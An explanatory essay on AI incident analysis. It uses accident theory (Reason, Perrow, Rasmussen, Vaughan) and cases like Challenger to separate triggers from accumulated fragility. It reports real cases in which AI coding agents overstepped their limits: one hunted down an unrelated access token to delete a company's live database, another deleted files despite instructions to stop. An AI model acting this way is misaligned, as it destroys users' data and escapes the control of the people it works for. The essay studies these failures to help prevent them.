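# Accumulated Fragility and Proximate Triggers in AI Incident Analysis

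## What separates a trigger from accumulated fragility?

AI incident analysis is the study of how artificial intelligence systems cause harm and what could have prevented it. Analysts reconstructing a failure can look at the trigger, or proximate cause, which is the event or input that immediately set the failure off. They can also look at the state of the system beforehand, including any accumulated fragility, which is a loss of safety margin over time that lets ever smaller triggers cause failure. Accident researchers and ecologists have studied sudden breakdowns in these terms for decades. For AI, the open question is whether pre-release tests and public incident records, which deal mostly with triggers, miss the slower process.

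A database deletion at PocketOS in April 2026 can be viewed in terms of its trigger or the fragility that had accumulated beforehand. PocketOS is a small company whose software car-rental firms use to run their bookings. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. An AI agent (a model that carries out tasks in several steps by using tools) was doing routine work in the company's test environment when it ran into a mismatch of login credentials. The agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 running in the code editor Cursor, searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. It then sent a single delete command to Railway, which hosted the data, and the live database was gone nine seconds later.

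That account explains the failure by its trigger. Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, describes most of the accumulated fragility behind it. Railway's API, the interface through which programs send it commands, carried out any authenticated deletion immediately and with no way to undo it, although the company's dashboard gave human users 48 hours to reverse a deletion. PocketOS had created the token only to manage web domains, but it carried the widest access Railway issues. The deletion also made the backups appear lost, and Crane fell back on a three-month-old copy before Railway recovered the data. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to narrow a token's access, while Abdelwahab writes that narrower tokens existed but that the steps for creating one did not make the right choice obvious. In both versions, a token meant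 for managing web domains could already destroy the business's records before the agent started work.

Which explanation people prefer can depend on what they have at stake. In December 2025, part of Amazon's cloud service went down for 13 hours. The *Financial Times* reported, as relayed in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes, and it deleted and rebuilt the environment. Amazon replied that the cause was misconfigured access controls, not AI. The two accounts are compatible, because the newspaper described the trigger and Amazon described an underlying condition. Amazon addressed that condition by requiring a second reviewer for access to live systems.

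### The terms

The most widely used definitions of AI harm come from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The harm may be to health, the running of critical infrastructure, human or other legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is defined the same way, except that the event or circumstance "could plausibly lead to" such harm. The PocketOS deletion counts as an incident under the property heading, which covers financial loss. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (OECD, 2026), an entry with AI-generated text in the organisation's incident monitor, classifies the deletion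 as an incident because the harm was "realized, not just potential".

Perset and Aranda classify two things as hazards: near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not, and elements of a system's design, training and operating context that could lead to harm. An agent's failed attempt to delete a database is therefore a hazard, and so is a token with excessive permissions left in a file. The attempt happened at a particular time, while the token may have been there for years. To tell whether a system is growing more fragile, an analyst has to separate such events from lasting conditions, because a count of hazards combines them.

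Accident researchers' term "latent condition" is a better name for the standing weakness. The psychologist James Reason split the causes of accidents into active failures, the unsafe acts of people in direct contact with a system, and latent conditions, which arise from earlier decisions by designers, managers and writers of procedures. Reason (2000), in *Human error*, writes that latent conditions can lie dormant for years before they combine with active failures and local triggers. He first called them latent failures but came to regret it. A blog report of one of his talks, *Meeting Professor James Reason CBE* (2012), records his example of the oxygen in a fire, which is a condition even though nothing about it has failed. Railway's API fits that description well because it did exactly what its designers had built it to do.

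A system's safety margin is the distance between how it is operating and the point at which it fails. Resilience is its ability to absorb a disturbance and return to normal. After the deletion, Railway extended the 48-hour undo to its API. This makes the service more resilient to mistaken commands, but it doesn't make agents less likely to send them.

Ecologists have described how fragility accumulates before a sudden change. *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems* (2001), a *Nature* paper led by the ecologist Marten Scheffer, reports that many different events can tip a lake or reef into a new state, but that a loss of resilience usually comes first. Scheffer and Carpenter (2003) describe reefs where a single species of sea urchin kept the algae down. When disease struck the urchins, algae quickly overgrew the coral. The disease was the trigger, but a reef with other grazers might have survived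 it. They note that a tiny change is enough to cause a large, sudden shift when a system is close to a threshold, even though people look for a large external cause.

### Both are necessary, but they are not equally easy to find

PocketOS would have kept its database that Friday if the agent had not issued the delete command. If the company had been able to undo the deletion, the same command would have caused only a short disruption. The command and the missing undo were both necessary for the loss, and neither was sufficient alone. Reason holds that nearly all adverse events combine active failures with latent conditions in this way. It is therefore more useful to ask which of the two somebody could have measured or changed in advance than to argue over which was the real cause.

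Reason favours addressing latent conditions because people can identify and repair them before anything goes wrong, whereas the specific form of an active failure is hard to foresee. He compares active failures to mosquitoes, which keep coming however many one swats, and latent conditions to the swamps where they breed. His argument applies fairly directly to AI agents. Someone could have listed in advance the access tokens that allowed an agent to run a delete command, even though nobody could have listed every chain of steps that might lead it to do so.

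Investigators who know how an incident ended can always find conditions that preceded it, and the same conditions usually exist in many places where nothing happened. Crane says that the API's design affected every Railway customer with live data on the platform. A weakness they all shared cannot explain why PocketOS lost its database in April and another firm did not. It shows that these customers were exposed, but an analyst needs evidence of change over time to show that fragility had accumulated.

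Frameworks built for AI do not yet clearly separate triggers from accumulated fragility. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts causes into three groups. System factors, such as training data, predispose an agent to failure. Contextual factors, such as the agent's tools and inputs, precipitate the failure. Cognitive errors are the mistakes in understanding or action that come closest to the harm. The contextual group includes both triggers, such as a malicious web page that hijacks an agent, and latent conditions, such as excessive access to tools. Sorting causes by location helps in deciding who should fix them, but gives little information about how long they had been present.

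### A model of shocks and margin

A little arithmetic shows why a shrinking margin is hard to notice. Suppose that shocks hit a system at random, on average one a day. A shock is anything that pushes towards failure, such as a strange input, a mistaken command or a burst of traffic. Each has a size X, and the system fails when X exceeds its safety margin m. If the sizes follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, so that small shocks are common and large ones rare, the chance that any one shock causes failure is

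P(X > m) = e^(−m).

With m = 10, the chance is about 0.0000454, or one in 22,000. With m = 5, it is about 0.0067, or one in 148. Halving the margin therefore multiplies the risk by e^5, or about 148. Yet the weaker system still absorbs more than 99% of shocks, and on most days it performs the same as the stronger one.

The table adds near misses, which here means shocks that stop less than 3 units short of the margin.

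| Margin m | Chance of failure per shock | Average wait for a failure | Chance of 30 days without failure | Near misses expected in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0000454 | 60 years | 99.9% | 0.03 |
| 7 | 0.00091 | 3 years | 97% | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 5 months | 82% | 3.9 |

A month without a failure is the likely result in every row, so it is weak evidence of safety. An operator would need about 445 days without a failure to rule out a margin of 5 with 95% confidence, and a system with that margin fails after 148 days on average. Near misses give earlier warning. In this model they outnumber failures by 19 to one at any margin, and the weakest system produces about four in a month, though it will probably not fail in that time. Reason writes that without analysis of near misses, hospital staff have no way of knowing where the "edge" is until they fall over it. Near misses can be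 counted only if someone records how close each shock came to causing a failure, which an ordinary log of successes and failures leaves out.

In the model, the average shock that breaks a system has size m + 1, so it falls from 11 to 6 as the margin halves from 10 to 5. A shock larger than 6 arrives only about once in 400 days, so it could seem a satisfying explanation to an investigator. But the same system would almost certainly have absorbed that shock at its old margin.

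Prevention can target either triggers or accumulated fragility. Blocking half of all shocks halves the failure rate, and so does adding 0.69 to the margin. Which is easier depends on the system.

The factor of 148 depends heavily on the exponential assumption. If very large shocks were more common, with the chance of exceeding m falling as 1/m², halving the margin would only quadruple the risk. Real AI systems also have no single agreed margin, and one failure can change the odds of the next. The model supports only the conclusion that risk can rise a great deal while the visible record stays the same.

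### Built-in and accumulated fragility

A system may have a thin margin because it was designed that way or because the margin wore down. A margin of 5 may have been 5 since the first day, or it may have started at 10. The two systems are identical on the day of the failure, but only the second could have shown a trend beforehand. One careful inspection may be enough to find built-in fragility, while detecting accumulated fragility requires measuring the same quantity repeatedly.

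Even then, failures are a poor measure of fragility. If the margin in the model falls steadily from 10 to 5 over 500 days, the chance of having no failures in that time is about 51%, and nearly two thirds of the total risk comes in the last 100 days. About half of all operators in that position would therefore have a good safety record despite losing half their margin.

The PocketOS case contains both kinds. Immediate deletion was built in. Abdelwahab writes that the API had always worked this way and that automated deployment scripts relied on it. The engineers who wrote those scripts knew what each command was for. By his account, agents and customers with much more varied experience then began using the API, and the assumptions behind it "are getting stretched as a result". This is a loss of margin by the definition above, because the change in use brought the system closer to failure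 even though the code stayed the same. However, this is a vendor's explanation after the event, and he gives no figures for it. A weekly count of delete commands from agents could help confirm it.

Accident theories differ in a similar way. Normal accident theory explains accidents mainly by how designers have connected a system's parts, while work on drift into failure describes how organisations lose safety margin through everyday decisions. The accumulative account of existential risk extends the idea of drift to whole societies.

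Perset and Aranda observe that smaller AI incidents can add up to a serious one, and they worded their definition to allow for this. Anyone who counts incidents can see that kind of harm accumulating, but fragility can build without any harm.

### Four questions for any case

Comparing one failure with another requires putting the same questions to each:

1. What was the trigger?
2. Which conditions preceded it?
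3. Which signals were visible at the time?
4. Would a test for specific inputs have found the problem?

The third question guards against hindsight by counting only evidence that someone could have read before the failure. A fair amount of it existed before the PocketOS failure. By Crane's account, Railway's documentation already stated that wiping a volume, its unit of storage, also deletes the backups, and users had been asking for years for tokens with narrower permissions. In December 2025, a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug after an agent deleted files despite explicit instructions to stop. These scattered warnings concerned separate weaknesses, and none of them measured how much safety margin remained.

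The fourth question concerns evaluations, the planned tests that developers run on an AI model or system, usually before release. When Crane reported the deletion, Railway's chief executive replied, "We have evals for this." The one set of tests that Abdelwahab describes covers Railway's own assistant, but the agent at PocketOS was Cursor's and called the API directly. Testers feeding inputs to an agent could have caught this failure only by combining a credential mismatch, an over-powerful token and a live deletion command in one scenario. A simpler test, deleting a scratch volume through the API and then trying to recover it, would have exposed the missing undo without any AI model.

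## Why do complex systems fail without a large cause?

The PocketOS deletion required a credential mismatch, a token with too much power and an API with no undo, none of them remarkable alone. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory to explain such combinations after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. It holds that the parts of some systems are connected in such a way that small failures will eventually combine into a serious accident, however hard people try to prevent it.

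### Interactive complexity and tight coupling

Perrow classifies systems by their interactive complexity and by how tightly their parts are coupled. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) defines interactive complexity as the potential for parts to interact in unplanned ways that operators cannot see or cannot immediately understand. Tight coupling leaves little time or slack to stop a fault from spreading.

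Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* gives signs of complexity and tight coupling. Complex systems have feedback loops, shared components and controls that affect one another, and their operators rely on indirect readings. In tightly coupled systems, steps can't be delayed or reordered, and only one method will reach the goal. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so engineers can understand its failure even when they can't stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because it can find a substitute for an absent teacher and a dean can retract a bad decision.

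Systems that are both highly complex and tightly coupled are dangerous because two or more failures can interact in a way nobody foresaw and spread before anyone works out what is happening. Perrow calls this a system accident. He considers it "normal" because it is inherent in the design, though he expects it to be rare. Accidents caused by the failure of a single component are far more common, and he thinks people could prevent most of them.

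Perrow also describes a dilemma for managers. Tight coupling requires fast central decisions, while complexity requires decisions by the people closest to the fault, and an organisation can't easily do both. He concludes that society should abandon, shrink or redesign the systems with the most catastrophic potential.

### Three Mile Island

Unit 2 of the plant was running at 97% power just after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979 when the pumps supplying its steam generators stopped. The steam generators carry heat away from the reactor's coolant. The pumps probably stopped because water had leaked into the air lines that controlled some valves, as it had at least twice before. The table compares events in the plant with what its operators could see. The operators judged how full the reactor was by the water level in the pressurizer, a tank that keeps the coolant under pressure.

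| Time after the pumps stopped | In the plant | In the control room |
|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | A relief valve has opened to release pressure, and the reactor shuts down, both as designed | Alarms sound, and more than 100 follow within minutes |
| 13 seconds | The relief valve should close but sticks open | A light shows that the signal to close has gone out, and the operators assume the valve has shut |
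| 14 seconds | Emergency pumps start, but closed valves block their water | An operator sees the pumps running and misses two warning lights, one of them under a maintenance tag |
| 2 minutes | Injection pumps automatically add about 1,000 gallons of water a minute | The pressurizer level is rising, which suggests too much water |
| About 4½ minutes | Injection falls below 100 gallons a minute | The operators have cut it, as their training taught them to do when the level rises |
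| 5½ minutes | Coolant boils, and steam pushes water into the pressurizer | The level rises further, and the operators start draining coolant |
| 2 hours 22 minutes | The leak stops | Someone has closed a backup valve |

At Three Mile Island, more than a third of the coolant escaped in the first 100 minutes, and over half the core melted. The President's Commission on the accident found that the core would have survived, even with the relief valve stuck open, if the operators had left the injection pumps alone. A hot drain pipe should have revealed the leak, but the pipe had been hot for some time because a valve was leaking slightly, so the crew discounted the heat. Perrow counts four failures, three of which had happened before. The operators could easily have handled any one of them alone.

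A very similar trigger and human response had done no serious damage 18 months earlier, when the safety margin was larger. At the Davis-Besse plant in September 1977, a relief valve stuck open, the pressurizer level rose, and operators wrongly interfered with injection. But that reactor was at 9% power, and someone closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes.

Davis-Besse also weakens Perrow's claim that designers could not have anticipated the accident, even though the operators could not understand it as it happened. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer had warned in a memo that the Davis-Besse event would quite possibly have uncovered the core at full power. Neither the manufacturer nor the regulator passed the correct instructions on to other plants. The Commission added that, based on figures in a 1974 safety study, an accident like this was to be expected within the 400 reactor-years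 that American plants had already run.

### Holes in the defences, or a loss of control?

High-risk plants have several layers of defence so that no single fault can cause a disaster. In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, Reason (1990) represents an organisation as five planes, one behind another: senior decision makers, line managers, preconditions such as trained staff and sound equipment, the work itself, and the defences. Every plane has weaknesses, and an accident needs a path through all five at once. Later drawings showed the planes as slices of Swiss cheese. According to *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, the holes in the slices open and close at random.

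Reason argues that most weaknesses start far from the scene of an accident. He cites an industry analysis of 180 significant events at nuclear plants, which identified 387 root causes and found that operators initiated only about 8% of those causes. He also points out that layered defences make a system opaque to the people running it.

How much protection layers give depends on whether they fail independently. If each of four layers is out of action 10% of the time, independently of the others, all four are out together 0.01% of the time. If a shared condition, such as a cut in the maintenance budget, also disables all four 1% of the time, that figure rises to about 1%. The *Challenger* space shuttle had a backup rubber seal behind the first, but the failure of one led to the failure of the other. Managers had also been convinced that a launch in cold weather was safe partly because of the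 backup.

The engineer Nancy Leveson argues that an accident can happen without a broken part. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander. When the probe's legs unfolded during descent, they produced spurious signals, as engineers expected. The landing software was built to treat such signals as touchdown, so it shut off the engines and the probe crashed. The legs, software and engines all met their specifications, but the designers had overlooked how they would interact.

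Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. Engineers define constraints, such as a minimum distance between aircraft, and accidents happen when software, operators, managers or regulators do not enforce them. Each controller, human or automated, relies on a model of the process it controls, and danger arises when that model stops matching reality. At Three Mile Island, for example, the relief-valve light showed the command sent to the valve when the operators needed to know the valve's position.

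Reason could describe the lander's missing requirement as a latent failure by its designers, so both theories can often account for the same accident. They differ mainly on how to prevent the next one. Reason wants safety staff to find and remove weaknesses before a trigger exposes them, because he thinks more weaknesses mean more risk. In Leveson's view, an inspector could approve every part of the lander and still miss the danger, because it lay in how the parts interacted. Adding backups would not have removed it. Her approach suits failures of design and coordination, while layered defences work best against independent, random faults.

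Neither side has shown that its method predicts accidents better. Reason wrote that his account would lose its value if people could identify latent failures only in hindsight. He called for general indicators of a system's health that track accident risk across many systems, which he did not have in 1990. Leveson and colleagues used their method to simulate a NASA exploration programme and found that pushing for faster development would shorten the schedule by less than 2% while greatly reducing safety. This result depends on the simulation's assumptions and does not measure how often such programmes fail.

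### Two results from physics

Physicists have studied much simpler systems where a tiny disturbance can have a large effect. Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld (1987), in *Self-Organized Criticality*, introduced a model usually known as the sandpile. Grains fall one at a time into randomly chosen boxes on a square grid. A box that reaches four grains spills one into each neighbouring box, and grains that spill over the edge are lost. A spill can bring a neighbour to four grains, so that it spills too and an avalanche starts.

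A grid of three boxes by three is enough to see the effect:

- If every box holds two grains, adding one to the centre does nothing.
- If the centre holds three and the other boxes two, the added grain causes a single spill.
- If every box holds three, the same grain causes ten spills and throws 12 of the 28 grains off the grid.

After that last avalanche the centre is empty, and adding another grain there causes no avalanche. The grains are identical, so only the state of the pile explains the different outcomes.

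On a large grid, the pile builds up by itself to a state in which avalanches of all sizes occur. The review *Self-organized criticality* reports that their sizes follow a power law, so large avalanches are rarer than small ones by a fixed mathematical rule, and no size is typical. The model shows that a small trigger can cause a large failure, and that events with no visible effect can bring a system closer to collapse.

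It does not prove that companies or power stations behave like sandpiles. Even real piles of grain don't always behave as the model predicts. Creutz, in a review also titled *Self-organized criticality*, reports that experiments with long-grain rice matched the prediction, while short-grain rice gave ambiguous results. If grain shape matters that much, an analyst needs direct evidence before applying the model to an organisation, whose members can also see trouble building up and act on it.

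Carlson and Doyle's *Highly Optimized Tolerance* instead explains fragility as a by-product of good design. Their model is a forest on a grid. A spark burns the tree it hits and every tree connected to that one, and gaps between trees act as firebreaks. A planner who knows where sparks usually land puts most of the firebreaks there. In one version, a program adds trees one at a time, placing each where it most improves the expected result. At its best, the surviving trees cover more than 90% of the grid on average.

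The cost of this success appears when conditions change. Imagine 100 trees and enough firebreaks to make 11 blocks. With equal blocks, a spark burns about nine trees wherever it lands. Now suppose that 99% of sparks hit one half of the forest. A planner can divide that half into ten blocks of five trees and leave the other half as one block of 50. The average loss falls to

0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 50 = 5.45 trees.

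If sparks later start to land evenly across the forest, the average loss becomes

0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 50 = 27.5 trees,

which is three times the loss with equal blocks. No tree or firebreak has moved. The optimised forest is also sensitive to small flaws, since one tree growing in a firebreak lets the fire through.

Carlson and Doyle write that their model is "emphatically not meant to realistically represent any specific system". Investigators can still use it to ask which shocks a real organisation prepared for and what that preparation left exposed. It also suggests a remedy, which is to accept a lower yield in exchange for more tolerance of flaws and surprises. But it cannot be used to estimate how likely a surprise is. Investigators also cannot tell which model applies from a power law in the sizes of past accidents, because both models produce one.

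Machine learning has a similar trade-off. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes systems that developers trained to cope with random disturbances but that were still catastrophically vulnerable to deliberately chosen ones. Image classifiers trained to resist such attacks lose some accuracy on ordinary images.

### Are such accidents inevitable?

Perrow's dimensions are hard to measure. He lists features rather than defining a scale, and he gives each industry a single position on his chart. In a passage that Leveson and colleagues quote, he concedes that he may have inferred some of those positions from a rough idea of how often each industry had accidents. If he did, his theory partly assumes what it is meant to explain. Leveson and colleagues add that the chart puts aircraft and nuclear weapons in the most dangerous corner, although commercial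 flying is very safe and no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. Mining ranks fairly low on the chart but has a poor safety record.

Perrow has a partial answer, since his theory predicts system accidents and he attributes most mining accidents to component failures. He also cites a 1999 study of the petroleum industry by Wolf and Berniker, which he says measured both dimensions effectively and supported the theory. However, this answer depends on deciding which accidents count as system accidents, and experts disagree even about famous cases. Perrow excludes the 1986 Chernobyl disaster because he blames it on large, avoidable mistakes. Reason emphasises that the emergency cooling was switched off under the test plan and that the operators then disabled the remaining defences. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, cite the disaster as an example of components interacting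 badly while working as their designers had imagined. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* notes more generally that an investigator's accident model shapes the results.

High-reliability researchers challenge Perrow more directly. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues studied US air traffic control, a Californian electricity system and two Navy aircraft carriers, all of which did hazardous work under time pressure with almost no catastrophic failures. The researchers credited technical skill, backup systems, constant learning and a strong commitment to safety. The organizations also got around Perrow's dilemma about central control by changing who had authority as conditions changed. Authority followed rank in routine work but passed to whoever had the relevant skill when the pace rose, and in an emergency everyone took up a rehearsed role.

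The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on accidents and near misses in the US nuclear weapons system. By Perrow's account, Sagan found high-reliability theory inadequate. Production pressure and the interests of rival groups often took priority over safety, and organisations either failed to learn from accidents or drew harmful lessons from them. Sagan also argued that backup devices can do more harm than good. Dulac and colleagues give the example of the Fermi reactor in Michigan. In 1966, a piece of zirconium installed there as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

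Leveson and colleagues note that Sagan's near misses can be read as proof of luck or of strong defences. Choosing between those readings would require knowing how much safety margin remained each time.

A better objection to the high-reliability research is that the organisations it studied were not tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far apart, which leaves time to correct mistakes. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay a landing. The researchers also selected organisations for their good records, so they could not tell which practices had produced those records. On this reading, the evidence supports Perrow's view of what makes systems dangerous but undermines his claim that accidents are inevitable, because designers can reduce coupling. Perrow accepts part of this, noting that air traffic control became less tightly coupled over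 time and that the year 2000 computer failures stayed isolated because the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought.

Williams and Yampolskiy describe an attempt to reconcile normal accident theory with high reliability theory by considering how organisations change over time. In this account, an organisation may begin as highly reliable and become prone to normal accidents as its everyday practice drifts from its procedures.

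### Do AI agents fit?

Kroll and colleagues make the fullest case for applying this research to AI. They argue that benchmark scores, filters and guard models (AI models that check another model's output) concern individual components, and that good components are necessary for a safe system but do not guarantee one. In one of their examples from ordinary software, a badly formatted update to a security program crashed computers worldwide and disrupted transport and finance. They also criticise the Swiss cheese model for assuming that failures are random.

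The paper offers site reliability engineering, which large technology companies use to keep online services running, as a positive example. Engineers and managers agree in advance on how much failure they will tolerate, and they delay new features when a service exceeds that limit. The paper acknowledges that this works only if leaders keep to the agreement. Its wider argument has the opposite weakness to the high-reliability research, since most of its cases ended in disaster. The paper also says that the same preconditions are widespread in the technology industry, so, like the weakness that all Railway's customers shared, they can't be used to identify which company will fail next.

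AI agents fit Perrow's description of interactive complexity well. Developers only partly understand how the agents reach decisions, and the people supervising them often depend on logs and summaries. Many agents may also run on the same model and share its weaknesses. If one copy of a model reviews another copy's work, both may make the same mistake, much as *Challenger*'s second seal failed with the first.

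Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, describes how this could produce an accident that humans can't understand. Some software teams may let agents respond first when a service breaks. He expects agents to fix many faults, but eventually to encounter one they can't handle and make it worse. The engineers who then step in would have to understand both the original fault and the agents' failed repairs at once, possibly while the agents kept trying. The engineers in this forecast would be in a similar position to the operators at Three Mile Island, whose own actions had changed the plant they were trying to understand.

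Coupling is harder to judge. Agents act quickly, but they can usually pause, reorder their steps or try another method, which Perrow lists as signs of loose coupling. That flexibility can also be dangerous because an agent may find a way around a barrier, as the PocketOS agent did when it searched for another token. How tightly an agent is coupled to the systems it works on depends mostly on its permissions and on whether people can reverse its actions. At Railway, the same delete command was loosely coupled through the dashboard, where users could undo it, but tightly coupled through the API.

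Putting all AI agents in Perrow's most dangerous quadrant would therefore be a mistake, as it was to give every nuclear plant or every aircraft the same position. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise holds that applying Perrow's theory to a particular AI deployment requires an account of the relevant interactions. One practical measure of coupling is how long people have to notice an agent's action before its effects become permanent.

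On aircraft carriers, even the lowest-ranking sailor may abort a landing, because in open water that almost always moves the aircraft to a safer state. Leveson and colleagues point out that this authority covers only the decision to abort. An operator could likewise let an agent stop or postpone its work at any time but require a person's approval for any irreversible deletion.

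## How do organisations lose safety margin without noticing?

A rule that a person must approve every irreversible deletion protects a company only while people follow it. After several hundred requests without a mishap, a manager might exempt small deletions, and later any deletion that resembles an earlier one. Each exemption saves time and appears to do no harm. Researchers have studied this gradual loss of safety margin since the 1970s, in shipping, spaceflight, nuclear power and healthcare. They broadly agree that it happens through ordinary decisions, but they give different reasons why nobody stops it.

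### Turner's incubation period

In *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), the sociologist Barry Turner called the time before a disaster its incubation period. An organisation starts with beliefs about which hazards matter and with rules to match. Events that contradict those beliefs then build up, but people overlook or misread them. Eventually a trigger makes the contradiction impossible to ignore, and after the disaster people revise their beliefs and rules. In *System Effects, Failure, and Repair* (2024), the sociologist Diane Vaughan summarises Turner as concluding that people could have foreseen and avoided these disasters, but overlooked the early warnings because of their assumptions about hazards.

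During incubation, an organisation's beliefs about hazards become outdated as the hazards change. Staff who ignore an odd reading are usually acting sensibly given those beliefs, because the organisation's rules also define what counts as safe to ignore. This explains how warnings go unheeded, but it explains less well why an organisation would keep moving towards danger.

### Rasmussen's unseen boundary

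The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, argued that ordinary pressures push work towards danger. He pictures work as moving within three boundaries. Crossing the first bankrupts the company, crossing the second gives staff more work than they will accept, and crossing the third, the safety boundary, can cause an accident. Managers push for lower costs, and workers look for easier ways to do the job. People also keep trying small variations in how they work, which Rasmussen compares to the random motion of gas molecules. Under these two steady pressures, the variations tend to add up to a migration towards the safety boundary.

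Each step that reduces the safety margin looks reasonable because it saves money or effort and the job still gets done. The boundary of safe operation is hard to see because breaching one of several defences usually has no visible effect. How far one worker can safely go also depends on what people in other departments have done to the other defences.

Suppose three departments each maintain one defence against the same accident, and each defence is independently out of action 1% of the time. All three are out together one millionth of the time. If every department lets its defence's downtime rise to 10%, all three are out together one thousandth of the time. The joint risk has risen a thousandfold, though each department can see only a tenfold rise in its own defence's downtime.

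Rasmussen's example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987. A shipyard had added heavy equipment, truck companies habitually overloaded their vehicles, and passenger managers let too many people aboard, all of which made the ship less stable. Separately, time pressure and a transfer to a port with a different berth had changed how the crew docked. These people worked in different organisations or departments, and none of them could see the whole pattern. Rasmussen argues plausibly, but does not show, that if the final trigger had not occurred, another would very likely have caused the accident later.

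He argues from the model that a wider margin may not last, because people adapt to it and use it up, and that safety campaigns work only while somebody keeps up the pressure. He prefers to make the boundary visible and give people practice at working near it. However, the model is a drawing without units, so a manager cannot use it to calculate how much margin remains.

### The *Challenger* O-rings

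NASA's engineers could see the damage that preceded the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, and they measured it after each flight. *An Accident Rooted in History*, a chapter of the presidential commission's 1986 report on the accident, traces the history of that damage.

Each of the shuttle's two solid rocket boosters consisted of steel segments that crews joined at the launch site. Two rubber O-rings sealed each of these "field joints", and putty was meant to keep hot gas away from them. Similar rings sealed the joint at the nozzle. Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the contractor that built the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings.

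In a 1977 test, pressure bent the field joint open, although Thiokol had calculated that it would close, so the backup ring might lose contact just when it was needed. In December 1982, NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, stopped classifying the joint as having a dependable backup. Headquarters then waived the requirement for a dependable backup a week before the next flight. Several managers continued to believe that the backup would work in all but the worst cases.

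*Flight Readiness Review Treatment of O-ring Problems*, an appendix to the Commission's report, describes what inspectors found after each flight and what managers told the reviews that cleared later launches. The table shows the deepest erosion of a primary ring on selected flights, in thousandths of an inch.

| Flight | Deepest erosion | How managers treated it |
|---|---|---|
| 2, November 1981 | 53, field joint | Did not discuss it at the next reviews |
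| 10, February 1984 | 40, field joint | Called erosion "acceptable" for the first time |
| 12, August 1984 | 46, nozzle, with the first soot past a primary ring in these joints | Called erosion "allowable" |
| 15, January 1985 | 38, field joint, with heat reaching a backup ring | Called it an "acceptable risk" |
| 16, April 1985 | 68, nozzle | The Commission found no mention in any review |
| 17, April 1985 | 171, nozzle, with erosion of the backup ring | Imposed a launch constraint, then waived it for each later flight |
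| 22, October 1985 | 75, nozzle | Called it within "previously accepted experience" |
| 23, November 1985 | 39, nozzle | Told the top-level review that there were no anomalies |

Inspectors found erosion in these joints after only one of the first nine flights but after 11 of the next 15. Part of the reason was a safety check in which crews forced air into the joints before launch to test for leaks. The air blew holes in the putty that later let hot gas through. As NASA raised the test pressure on the nozzle joint in two stages, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12% to 56% and then 88%. Thiokol and NASA knew of the connection, but they wanted a test strong enough to prove that the ring could seal.

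However, erosion did not get deeper in the field joints, the type of joint that later failed. The worst figures on successive damaged flights were 53, 40, 28, 38 and 4. An analyst who tracked only this measurement would have seen a slight improvement, even though managers had clearly become willing to accept more damage.

A calculation and a test supported that acceptance. After flight 10, Thiokol calculated that erosion could not exceed 90 thousandths of an inch, and a test ring still sealed with 95 thousandths missing. On flight 17, a primary ring in a nozzle joint eroded by 171 thousandths. Thiokol's calculation had depended on the primary ring sealing, but engineers concluded that this one never had, and they responded with a stronger leak test. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested that the failed prediction for the nozzle joint also made the field-joint analysis suspect.

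### Vaughan's explanation

*Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) describes how NASA kept flying the space shuttle despite signs of danger. Each time engineers saw such a sign, managers formally acknowledged it, the engineers analysed it, managers accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew again. The first acceptance set a standard, and each safe return made that standard a precedent for the next decision. Vaughan named this process the normalization of deviance. She had begun by looking for misconduct, but abandoned that hypothesis after 13 months in the records.

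The evidence looked less alarming one flight at a time than it does in a table. Several flights without damage could follow a damaged one, which suggested a fix had worked. Other damage seemed unlikely to recur. Thiokol, for example, linked the damage on flight 15 to an exceptional cold spell in Florida. Once damage became frequent, people came to see it as routine.

Vaughan also explains why neither budgets nor reviews interrupted the process. The shuttle had won political support on the promise that it would largely pay for itself, so engineers and managers regarded compromises between cost, schedule and safety as normal. One booster manager told her that he had spent far more time on parachutes than on O-rings, because a parachute failure meant losing an expensive reusable booster. Vaughan's term "structural secrecy" describes how an organisation's structure can hide the seriousness of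 a problem even when nobody conceals it. At the lowest level of review, engineers could argue all day over thick packs of charts. By the top level, managers had cut these to two pages, with ten minutes to cover them.

She disputes the Commission's claim that managers broke rules to keep to a schedule. The phrase "acceptable risk" also appeared in the charts for other shuttle components, because NASA required engineers to judge the risk that remained after they had done all they could. A waiver was a signed record of an extra review. NASA's staff had departed from the design standard that gas should never reach the rings, and they had done so largely by following procedure.

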